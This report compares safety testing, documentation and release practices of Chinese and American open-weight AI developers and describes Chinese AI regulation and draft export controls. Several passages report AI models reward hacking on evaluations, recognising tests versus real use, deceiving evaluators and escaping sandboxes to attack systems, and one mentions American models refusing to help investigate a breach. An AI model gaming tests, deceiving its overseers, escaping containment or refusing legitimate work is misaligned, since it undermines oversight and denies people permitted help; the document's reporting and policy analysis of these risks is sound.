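# AI safety among Chinese and American open-weight developers, and US–China dialogue on AI risk

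## Open-weight models, their developers and the three questions

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone may download. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. As of December 2026, Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. The strongest American models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are closed. The public can use them only through an app or a paid API, which lets other software send requests to the model. This difference affects which safety measures a company can use and complicates any comparison between the two countries.

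### What a developer gives away with the weights

Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that during training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the system can predict text, and that these weights store much of what the model has learned. A closed developer keeps the file of weights on its own servers, while an open-weight developer posts it on a public site, usually Hugging Face. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model privately. They can also fine-tune it, meaning train it further, which can add skills or stop it from refusing harmful requests.

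The hardware needed to run an open-weight model varies widely. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of equipment to run at full capacity. But a compressed version of the small Qwen model that Alibaba published on December 4 runs on a single graphics card, according to *阿里开源 Qwen4-35B-A3B 模型*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

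A developer cannot take back an open-weight release. In September 2026 DeepSeek (2026) announced that it was phasing out its V4-Pro model, and from September 14 its hosted service redirected every request for V4-Pro to a newer model. But DeepSeek had released V4 openly, so anyone who had saved the weights could keep running them, and the company cannot switch those copies off. Similarly, a developer that found a dangerous flaw after release could publish a corrected version but couldn't make anyone adopt it.

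A model-level safeguard is protection trained into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse certain requests. A system-level safeguard is protection around a hosted model, such as input and output filters, monitoring or account bans. Anyone who downloads a model gets its model-level safeguards, though they may try to remove them, but not the system-level ones. An open-weight model can still have system-level protection when somebody hosts it. When Amazon began offering OpenAI's open models on its cloud, it advertised them in *OpenAI open weight models available today on AWS* together with a filtering product that it says blocks up to 88% of harmful content. A company that runs the same models on its own machines has no such filter unless it adds one.

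People often call these models "open-source", though most are less open than the term implies. An open-source model should come with enough information and code for outsiders to study how it was built, but researchers and standards groups still argue about how much of the training process that includes. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), describes release as a matter of degree and observes that few developers share their training data and training code. The Stanford computer scientist James Landay told Scientific American that this should make organisations cautious, since they might not know what is in a model or whether it sends data home. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, argues in Semafor that safety depends on who owns and operates the server rather than on who made the model. That addresses the worry about customers'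 data reaching China through a hosted service, but not Landay's concern about what is in a model, which applies on any server.

### The developers

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up that grew out of a hedge fund, made Chinese open models famous in January 2025. Its R1 reasoning model caused the chip maker Nvidia the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history. Meinhardt and colleagues caution against treating DeepSeek as the whole field, and count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen family, but its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, is closed, according to Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes Kimi. It put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face in early November, twelve days after launching the model on its own service,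 according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

Shanghai-based MiniMax unveiled M4 on December 3, 2026. As of that week, customers could use it only through the company's own services. MiniMax hopes to publish the weights within a few weeks, after internal and third-party safety reviews, according to Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026). Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM family of models. The latest version on sale is GLM-5.4, and Webster counts the earlier GLM 5.2 among the major open releases.

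On the American side, Meta popularised open-weight releases with Llama in 2023, and many Chinese labs initially built their own models on it. OpenAI now publishes the open family gpt-oss and Google publishes Gemma, but both offer their most capable systems only through services they control. Nvidia publishes Nemotron and has announced its next open-weight family, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Enters the Open Model Race With Ergo*. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, publishes Olmo with its training data and code, which makes Olmo open-source in the fuller sense.

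For most of this period, American open models were well behind Chinese ones. In December 2025, 22 releases from five Chinese labs ranked above the best American open model, gpt-oss-120b, on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users compare and rate answers. Developers can game such leaderboards, as Meinhardt and colleagues point out. Amazon narrowed the gap on December 1, 2026, when it introduced Ergo, its first internally developed open-weight model. In Amazon's own tests, Ergo ranked first among American open models on seven coding benchmarks and beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on one internal evaluation, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*.

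The table sets some of these models side by side. Parameters, for this purpose, are the individual weights.

| Developer | Model | Launched | Parameters | Weights downloadable? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 552 billion | Yes, MIT licence | DeepSeek |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | 2.4 trillion | No | Stan |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | August 2026 | 2.4 trillion | Yes, own licence | Qwen |
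| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | 2.8 trillion | Yes, own licence | Metro Libre |
| MiniMax | M4 | December 2026 | 2.74 trillion | Promised | Mediasat |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | About 120 billion | Yes | Amazon |
| Amazon | Ergo | December 2026 | 1.1 trillion | Yes, own licence | Business Standard |

In October, DeepSeek released an updated model, V4.1-Flash-1017, with better scores in reasoning and coding, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance*. It has not yet released a larger V4.1-Pro.

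### Downloads, and why companies give models away

Anyone can run open models on private machines, so nobody has a full count of who uses them, and downloads are the usual stand-in. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of all downloads from Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers for 15.8%. In September 2025 Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on the site. That same month, 63% of the new fine-tuned or derivative models there had a Chinese model as their base. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* gives Alibaba's own totals as more than 3 billion downloads and over 300,000 derivatives. Download counts don't measure the number of users, since one company's servers may fetch the same file many times. The share of derivatives is probably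 a better sign of influence, because somebody had to choose the base model and do further work on it.

A company might give away a model that was expensive to make partly because it is short of computing power, a shortage that American export controls on advanced chips have worsened since 2022. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 and within three days had to stop taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that publishing the weights lets such a company use hardware that other firms have already bought and built. He thinks the chip controls make this strategy more attractive but don't fully explain it.

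Start-ups also gain attention, which helps them attract investors and staff. Researchers at these labs see open release as a way to earn standing in the field, and Beijing's public encouragement is a further incentive. The companies still make money. Moonshot went on selling access to Kimi, and its annual recurring revenue passed $1 billion in August, according to a Bloomberg figure in Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026). DeepSeek and Z.ai, which have no large cloud business, work with other providers to install models for clients.

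Licence terms have shifted with these interests. In 2025 developers were moving towards very permissive licences, as Meinhardt and colleagues document for Qwen and DeepSeek. In 2026 the largest models came with conditions. A firm that sells Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Alibaba set a similar threshold of $50 million in revenue over twelve months for the largest Qwen3.8 model. DeepSeek, however, has kept the MIT licence, which imposes almost no conditions.

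Alibaba has switched between open and closed releases more than any other developer. Earlier in 2026 it offered the most powerful Qwen 3.6 model only through its API. Webster thinks the likeliest reason is commercial. Unlike the start-ups, Alibaba owns a huge cloud business, so it has the machines to serve users itself and wants to sell them other services. A commentary in AI Central links a similar retreat in Alibaba's image and video models to the company's target of $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years. Then in August Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. Webster calls this a return to openness, though the Qwen team describes it as the first open release of a model in its top "Max" class. Alibaba left image input out of the downloadable version, which handles only text, but offers it in the hosted one.

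In November Alibaba again kept its flagship model closed. It promised smaller Qwen4 models with open weights and introduced upgraded security measures after a series of incidents raised concern about open-weight models and hacking, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Caution and cloud revenue are both reasons to keep the flagship closed, so it is hard to know how much each influenced the decision.

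### Country or openness?

Most studies of the subject compare Chinese open models with American closed ones, since those are each country's best-known products. These comparisons vary both the developer's country and whether the weights are open. Webster cites an analysis by the US and UK governments that compared recent top Chinese models with the top American ones. The testers rated the Chinese models significantly behind in offensive cyber ability, and noted that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. A developer that publishes weights, whether Chinese or American, cannot apply filters or account bans to copies that others run, so these findings are not necessarily specific to Chinese companies.

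Three other comparisons would help to separate the effects:

- Chinese open models against American open models, for instance Kimi K3.1 Pro against Ergo.
- Chinese closed models against American closed models, for instance Qwen4-Max against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.
- One company's published weights against the version it hosts itself.

None of these comparisons is perfect. Until Ergo, the American open models were mostly much weaker than the Chinese ones, and a weak model can do less harm however readily it complies. The downloadable and hosted versions of Qwen3.8 differ in more than their filters. What a test measures also depends on how the testers accessed the model. If they ran downloaded weights, they measured only the model-level safeguards, but if they used the developer's API, they may also have measured the developer's filters.

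The line between Chinese and American models is a little blurred. DeepSeek built some of the smaller versions of R1 by training Meta's Llama 3 models on R1's outputs, a method called distillation. American developers have also trained models on Chinese ones' outputs. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) gives Nvidia's Nemotron as an example of a model trained on DeepSeek's outputs. Distillation could plausibly also pass a habit of refusing, or of failing to refuse, from one country's models to the other's.

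### The three questions

The first question is how Chinese and American open-weight developers compare in testing, documenting and safeguarding the models they release. The comparison separates the effects of openness from those of nationality as far as the evidence allows.

The next question is what Chinese and American researchers and officials have achieved, and could achieve, through talks with each other on AI risk. Diplomats classify such talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials, Track 1.5 talks include both officials and private experts, and Track 2 talks include only private experts.

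The last question is whether a capability lag of a few months makes safety work on open-weight models less urgent or only sets a deadline for it. Capability lag is the time between a leading model reaching a level of performance and a following model matching it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. Several Chinese experts have told Webster that if AI systems produce some extraordinary danger, the Americans will probably meet it first, and he suggests that officials in Beijing may expect to have time to block a release. Defenders could also use those months to repair software before attackers can download a model able to break it.

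## What the developers publish about safety

Developers publish safety information in model cards, technical reports and frontier safety frameworks. A model card accompanies a single model and usually gives its test scores, intended uses and limits. A technical report is longer and explains how the company built and trained the model. A frontier safety framework also covers future models. The company names danger thresholds in advance, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and promises certain precautions if tests show that a model has crossed one. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Most such efforts are voluntary.

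Because a developer cannot recall an open-weight model, testing before release is more important than it is for a closed one. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*, which examines DeepSeek-V4-Pro, points out that once somebody shares a way around a released model's safeguards, others can use it indefinitely. It therefore matters whether a developer set a threshold before testing, and whether it tested for cyber and biological misuse and for loss of control, meaning an AI system acting against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop. It also matters whether outsiders tested the model, whether the developer published the results, what conditions it attached to the release, and what it did afterwards.

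### Chinese model reports

DeepSeek's September 2026 report on V4.1-Flash describes the engineering in great detail, but its table of contents lists no section on safety. DeepSeek ran cybersecurity benchmarks on the model and presented the results as measures of skill.

The company has drawn criticism for this before. In December 2025 Shakeel Hashim wrote in Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* that the documentation for DeepSeek's V3.2 model didn't mention any pre-release safety tests. He thought V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, but said that if DeepSeek had skipped the tests, it was extremely irresponsible. He also conceded that the company might have run tests without publishing the results. DeepSeek may have done that with R1. Its paper on the model, published in *Nature* in September 2025, included a safety evaluation that was missing from the January version,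 though the company may have produced the evaluation because the journal's referees asked for it.

The V4.1-Flash report does deal with reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. DeepSeek took steps to limit it in evaluations. An October brief in *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, featured the company's work on the problem. Concordia is a Beijing-based organisation that studies AI safety and tests models. Z.ai took similar steps, according to its model card, *GLM-5.3*. For a test of finding software flaws, Z.ai removed each project's version history and blocked all but a few essential websites so that the model could not look up answers. In another test, Z.ai used a second AI model to catch forbidden downloads.

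These steps are somewhat relevant to loss of control, since a model that cheats is already doing something its operators didn't want. But their purpose is to keep the scores accurate. A developer can block cheating without learning how often the model would try it or whether the model would hide it.

The rest of the GLM-5.3 card is mostly coding, office-work and cyber scores. It gives no danger thresholds and reports no biological tests or outside safety testing. Outside firms ran two of the benchmarks, but both measure how well the model does useful work.

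Moonshot's card for Kimi K3 also left gaps. When Nvidia listed the model in its own catalogue, it noted that the original card did not disclose the pretraining datasets or how Moonshot had collected and labelled them. Kimi K3 did get an outside safety test before its weights were released, when the American and British governments studied its hacking ability. The testers were the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), according to NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI.

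Alibaba's May 2025 technical report on Qwen3 had no section on dangerous capabilities. The company's more recent safety announcements concern Qwen4-Max, a closed model. MiniMax has promised safety reviews of M4. If it publishes them, M4 will have an outside safety assessment, which GLM-5.3's model card lacks.

### Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, only on its own services. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). During that time, Z.ai restricted sensitive exploit features to vetted security partners and added safeguards meant to reject malicious requests. It published the weights on August 28.

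On ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks in which a model tries to exploit software flaws, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 completed 130 within six hours and its predecessor GLM-5.2 completed 39. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, completed 293. Z.ai wrote in the model card that cyber ability had "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up the last stage of training. According to Axios, Z.ai had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, so the improvement can't have been a complete surprise.

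eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* cites Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, as saying that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly justified a delay in releasing weights on safety grounds before. The American developer OpenAI had done so in July 2025, when it postponed its open model indefinitely and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed to run more safety tests, according to TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model*. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, the following month.

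The length of Z.ai's delay is weak evidence of caution on its own. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16 and promised the weights by July 27, and the wait for Kimi K3.1 Pro was about as long. So a gap of about two weeks between the hosted version and the download seems fairly normal for the Chinese labs, and it gives a company time to sell access without competition from other hosts. The testing Z.ai did in those two weeks would distinguish its delay, but the model card includes none of the results. A reader can't tell what Z.ai tested for, what it changed, or what finding would have made it withhold the weights.

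SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2* records that Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June under the MIT licence and advertised "no regional limits". GLM-5.3 has its own licence, which requires an organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion to go through a security review before it offers the model to outside customers, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). This requirement covers the largest cloud companies, which can host a model for millions of users, but not small hosting firms. A criminal group running the model on rented machines would ignore the licence.

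*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.ai's temporary guardrails with the lasting access controls of OpenAI and Anthropic. Z.ai acknowledged on X that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the published model. Hugging Face has since listed 37 compressed versions of GLM-5.3 and three fine-tuned ones.

Z.ai can still help defenders after it releases a model. Alongside GLM-5.3, it opened a public ledger of software flaws that its systems had found with Chinese security teams. The ledger covered 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, and Z.ai had disclosed 53 of the flaws at launch, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. It withheld the rest while it notified the projects. This work is useful, and few developers of open models have documented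 anything like it. But two weeks is very little time for volunteer maintainers to fix that many flaws, and anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 could presumably look for the same ones.

### Moonshot's curbs on hacking skill

Moonshot changed the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to make the model worse at hacking. Its staff found that cyber-related text and vulnerability-research tasks had got into two stages of training, according to The News' *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. One was mid-training, which comes between the initial training on huge amounts of text and the final refinement. The other was reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards success. Moonshot removed the cyber material from both stages and kept the general coding work.

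Moonshot compared the model with a similar version trained without these measures. On the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the unrestricted version scored 90.5% and the released one 81.0%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The released version failed to solve twice as many problems, but it still did better than its predecessor.

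This is better evidence than most developers publish because it compares two versions of one model, which isolates the effect of the safety measure. Removing knowledge also protects a model differently from teaching it to refuse. Someone who strips out refusals regains whatever skill lies underneath, but would have to train in a cyber skill the model lacks. The 81.0% score does not measure how much work that training would take, which is the important question.

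Moonshot also said it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is the closest the Chinese documents come to a danger threshold, but it is relative to other models. The limit rises as the best closed models get better at hacking, even if the software people depend on is no better defended. If the frontier passed the level at which a freely downloadable model would do great damage, Moonshot's rule would allow the company to release such a model. A fixed threshold would avoid this problem, but it would be harder for a company to keep to when its rivals release stronger models.

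Moonshot's announcement came about a week after the Chinese government proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools, so the company may have been acting partly on its own concerns and partly with the regulators in mind.

Within about ten weeks, two Chinese labs made opposite choices about their models' ability to find software flaws. Z.ai trained for it and gave defenders a head start, while Moonshot trained to reduce it. Neither choice is obviously wrong. A model that is poor at finding flaws is less useful to the people who fix them, and Moonshot itself said that open models can help more organisations inspect and secure their software, especially older systems that get little attention. Axios reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after American models refused to help.

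### Promises shared across companies

Seventeen Chinese companies have signed voluntary safety commitments coordinated by the AI Industry Alliance of China (Xu, 2026, *Experts examine AI's potential risks*). DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai were among the signatories in December 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and be more transparent. The commitments don't name a capability at which a company would have to stop, so it is hard to say that any company has broken them. Outsiders can check the transparency promise most easily, and a technical report with no safety section does little to fulfil it.

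In February 2026 thirteen companies signed further commitments on AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software. AI Safety in China also reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, expanded its safety benchmark that month to cover deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. But CAICT has usually published its results without naming the products. That may make companies more willing to take part, but customers can't use the results to check a particular developer's claims about its own model.

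The fullest Chinese counterpart to an American safety framework comes from a research institute, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published it with Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework sets two kinds of threshold for cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, manipulation and loss of control: "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" that no model should cross. The laboratory then assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models in a study of about 100 pages. The study's findings resembled those of Western labs, according to Import AI, a newsletter by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. So China has the expertise to run such tests, and that expertise is public. However, the framework doesn't bind DeepSeek or Moonshot, and the GLM-5.3 card doesn't use its thresholds.

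ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has reportedly created a department for AI data and safety on the same level as its main product divisions. According to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026), the department grew out of a data team set up in 2023, and its work includes finding, generating and cleaning training data and judging its quality. Clean data can make a model safer, as Moonshot's experiment suggests, but the reported duties don't include testing for dangerous abilities or any power to stop a release.

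### American open models

OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, from August 2025, covers most of what the Chinese documents lack. OpenAI tested the larger model against the "High" thresholds in its framework, which cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and reported that the model did not reach them. It also fine-tuned a version to be as harmful as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and had outside experts review the method. That version stayed below the thresholds too. The card is now more than a year old, and gpt-oss is much weaker than GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, so OpenAI has not yet had to show what it would do with an open model that reached a threshold.

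Other American developers publish less. Google's March 2025 report on Gemma 3 has only a short section on safety. Google used multiple-choice questions to test the model's knowledge of biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear hazards, and found that it was low. This is a fairly weak test, because it doesn't measure whether the model can guide somebody through practical work.

Nvidia attaches a standard form to its Nemotron models, with parts on bias, privacy, explainability, and safety and security. The form makes models easy to compare, but the safety part mainly covers intended uses and restrictions. Ai2's reports on Olmo give scores on public tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests. They set no danger thresholds, which matters less for a small model than for one near the frontier. But Ai2 goes further than any other developer discussed here in opening its training data,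 so outsiders can look up exactly which examples taught Olmo to refuse.

Amazon published a safety framework in February 2025, almost two years before it released Ergo. The framework sets thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction, for cyberattacks and for automated AI research, and Amazon promised not to deploy a model that crosses one without adequate safeguards. Amazon's own large models were closed then, so Ergo is the first for which keeping that promise requires safeguards that still work after people download the model.

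These documents vary about as much within each country as between the two. On danger thresholds, the GLM-5.3 card looks more like an Olmo report than like OpenAI's card. This may be partly because OpenAI and Amazon had already written frameworks for their closed models when they published weights, while Z.ai, Moonshot and Ai2 have released openly from early on and had no such framework to use. If so, a company's main business explains more of the gap than its nationality does, although Google and Nvidia also have frameworks and their model documents are still brief.

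### Company safety ratings

The best-known rating is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI. Its staff collect evidence on about three dozen indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Independent experts then grade each company in each area, and the institute averages the grades. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and two American companies, Meta and xAI, received grades in the D range. Moonshot and MiniMax were not in the index.

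SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates the frameworks by scoring each company's published text against dozens of weighted criteria on how the company would identify, measure, reduce and govern risks. Its 2025 ratings of twelve companies, none of them Chinese, ranged from 8% to 35%, with Anthropic scoring highest. This method can't assess a company that hasn't published a framework, whatever its safety practices.

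Critics object that these ratings reward disclosure over conduct. A company can gain marks for a promise it later breaks and lose marks because it keeps good tests private. The Future of Life Institute accepted part of this in its summer 2025 edition, warning that the index relies on self-governance and information sharing, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that Chinese firms already face state regulation. The objection applies less to the part of the index on current harms, which draws on outside tests of how models behave. Disclosure still has some value as a measure, because outsiders can't give a company credit for tests they can't know about, and journalists and employees can hold it to a published promise.

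The ratings are also harder to apply to open-weight models because they grade companies. OpenAI's C+ mostly reflects how it handles closed models, and a hospital or hacker that has downloaded gpt-oss gets none of the monitoring behind that grade. Moonshot's removal of cyber data changed the model that people download, but it would earn little credit under SaferAI's method unless the company also wrote a framework. The ratings give a reasonable idea of how much a company has publicly committed to, but they are little help in judging which downloaded model is safer.

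### What documents can and cannot show

A published document is good evidence of what a company was willing to endorse publicly. It also lets outsiders check the company's models against the limits it states, which they can't do if a company has stated none. When Moonshot releases its next model, for example, anyone with the right tests can see whether it extends the cyber frontier.

Missing information is much weaker evidence. The R1 paper shows that a developer can publish a safety evaluation months after releasing the model, and Chinese companies may also give regulators test results that they don't publish. But a long safety chapter can describe tests that were too easy. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so even a developer that reports everything honestly may understate what its model would do after release.

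Documents also describe the model as the developer shipped it, but others can modify an open-weight model after release. Stephen Casper, a contributor to the *International AI Safety Report*, said at a seminar in Washington that closed models have "a pretty rich toolkit" of protections, while for open models the main bottlenecks include risk management and governance. The GLM-5.3 release illustrates his point. Z.ai publicly acknowledged a danger and spent two weeks on it, but without a threshold or published results, nobody outside the company can judge whether it was right to release the weights on August 28.

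## What the two states require and what people in the labs say

As of December 2026, no law in force in China or the United States requires developers to prove a model is safe from misuse before publishing its weights. Both countries have rules that affect such releases indirectly. China regulates AI services offered to its own public and has begun to regulate AI technology that leaves the country. The US relies on voluntary arrangements at the federal level and on laws in two states.

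### China's rules for public services

China's main binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023 and cover companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Regulators can also inspect the training data, how workers labelled it, and the algorithms, according to Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*.

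A 2024 technical document from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, sets out the content tests. A company must ask its model at least 1,000 questions covering 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer, so a company can't pass by making the model refuse everything. TC260's first national standards on AI security, finalized in 2025, still concentrated on current harms rather than frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*.

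These tests require a developer to train a model to refuse some requests, but a model could pass them without anyone checking whether it can help a novice make a pathogen or break into a power company.

The measures also apply to the service, not the weights. Uploading a model to Hugging Face doesn't by itself trigger an assessment, because it doesn't count as serving the mainland public. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai do have to comply for the chatbots they run in China. Webster observes that some of the resulting political training ends up in the weights that foreigners download. An American company that hosts the same model has no duty to preserve that training.

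In October 2025 China's legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article promises state support for AI research and better monitoring of risks but creates no new legal requirements, as Concordia AI points out in *AI Safety in China #23*. A general AI law is still some way off. The government announced plans for one in 2023, but the legislature's later plans have been vaguer. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed letting the central government suspend the development or deployment of an AI technology that poses an extreme risk, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Zhou concedes that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a general AI law.

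### Loss of control and biology in Chinese guidance

The CAC's stated concerns about AI widened a great deal between August 2024 and September 2026. In an August 2024 interview about supervising AI, the agency's head, Zhuang Rongwen, named three misuses: leaks of personal information, fake information and violations of intellectual property, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. On September 1, 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape sandboxes, the sealed environments where developers test them, and attack real systems (Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*). Concordia AI reported that month that the regulator had also flagged risks from combining AI with biology.

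TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework has changed in the same direction. The first version, from 2024, covered flaws in AI systems and risks from their use. Version 2.0, from 2025, added effects on jobs and ethics, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that it treated catastrophic risks in more depth. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 released version 3.0 on September 14, 2026, after preparing it with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance.

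Version 3.0 of the framework covers models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, and it asks developers to check safety during training. Under its annex on AI agents, a company should give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, have a person approve high-risk actions, and cancel the agent's credentials when retiring it. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* compares these measures to personnel management. The commentary also notes that the framework covers threats to ideological security and treats foreign export controls that cut off supplies as a safety risk inherent in AI. An American reader who sees "AI safety" in a Chinese document should therefore check which of these risks the term covers.

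The framework is guidance and, as Zhao points out, gives no outside evaluator a legal right to see a model during training. But TC260 also writes the standards that companies follow, so parts of the framework may become requirements later. This has already started with agents. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that identifies "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to get better at detecting and stopping improper behaviour. Officials are now drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety. Such a rule suits a company that runs the agent itself. If somebody else downloads the weights and builds the agent, the original developer can't stop it from misbehaving, so the duty would have to fall on whoever runs it.

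State bodies also disagree about how urgent loss of control is. In November 2025 CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, ranked it a medium-to-low priority, judging that the harm would be very severe but was unlikely in the near term. The ranking predates the sandbox escapes of 2026, so it may no longer reflect CAICT's view.

### The draft export controls

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies whose export the state bans or licenses. Public comment closed on November 15. Two days later, the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the new catalogue as a draft in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The government may approve it before the end of the year, according to a Reuters source cited in CNews' *Китай ограничит вывоз технологий* (2026). One part, already in force since October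 16, requires a company to register with the commerce ministry before it sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or passes it into foreign ownership.

Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including the weights, if the model met any one of three conditions. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) sets them out:

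- The developer used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

No Chinese model yet meets the first condition. Epoch AI's estimates, cited by ChinaTalk, put the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Epoch AI also counts four Chinese models that met the second condition when the draft came out, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. The third could apply to much smaller models. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash has only 552 billion parameters, but Colville notes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that it was the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Safety is one of the measures, so a company could even need a licence because its model was unusually safe.

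For most open releases the licence looks like a formality. In answers published in full by ITHome (*商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术*, 2026), the commerce ministry said that open-sourcing AI technology would qualify for an automatic licence, and that a company could export almost as soon as it had reported the release. It also said that the controls do not cover technology that is already public, or foreign customers' use of a model through an API or app. On October 22 a state broadcaster's account reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing (ITHome, *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro a few weeks after registration became compulsory, although the model is well above the 2-trillion threshold.

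How the system will work in a dispute is harder to predict. China has no established procedure for automatic licences on technology exports. It does have one for goods imports, and Colville reports that those licences usually take ten working days. He thinks officials mainly want to monitor releases but could later use the system to delay or block them. In 2025 the commerce ministry badly disrupted global rare-earth supplies just by processing ordinary licences slowly.

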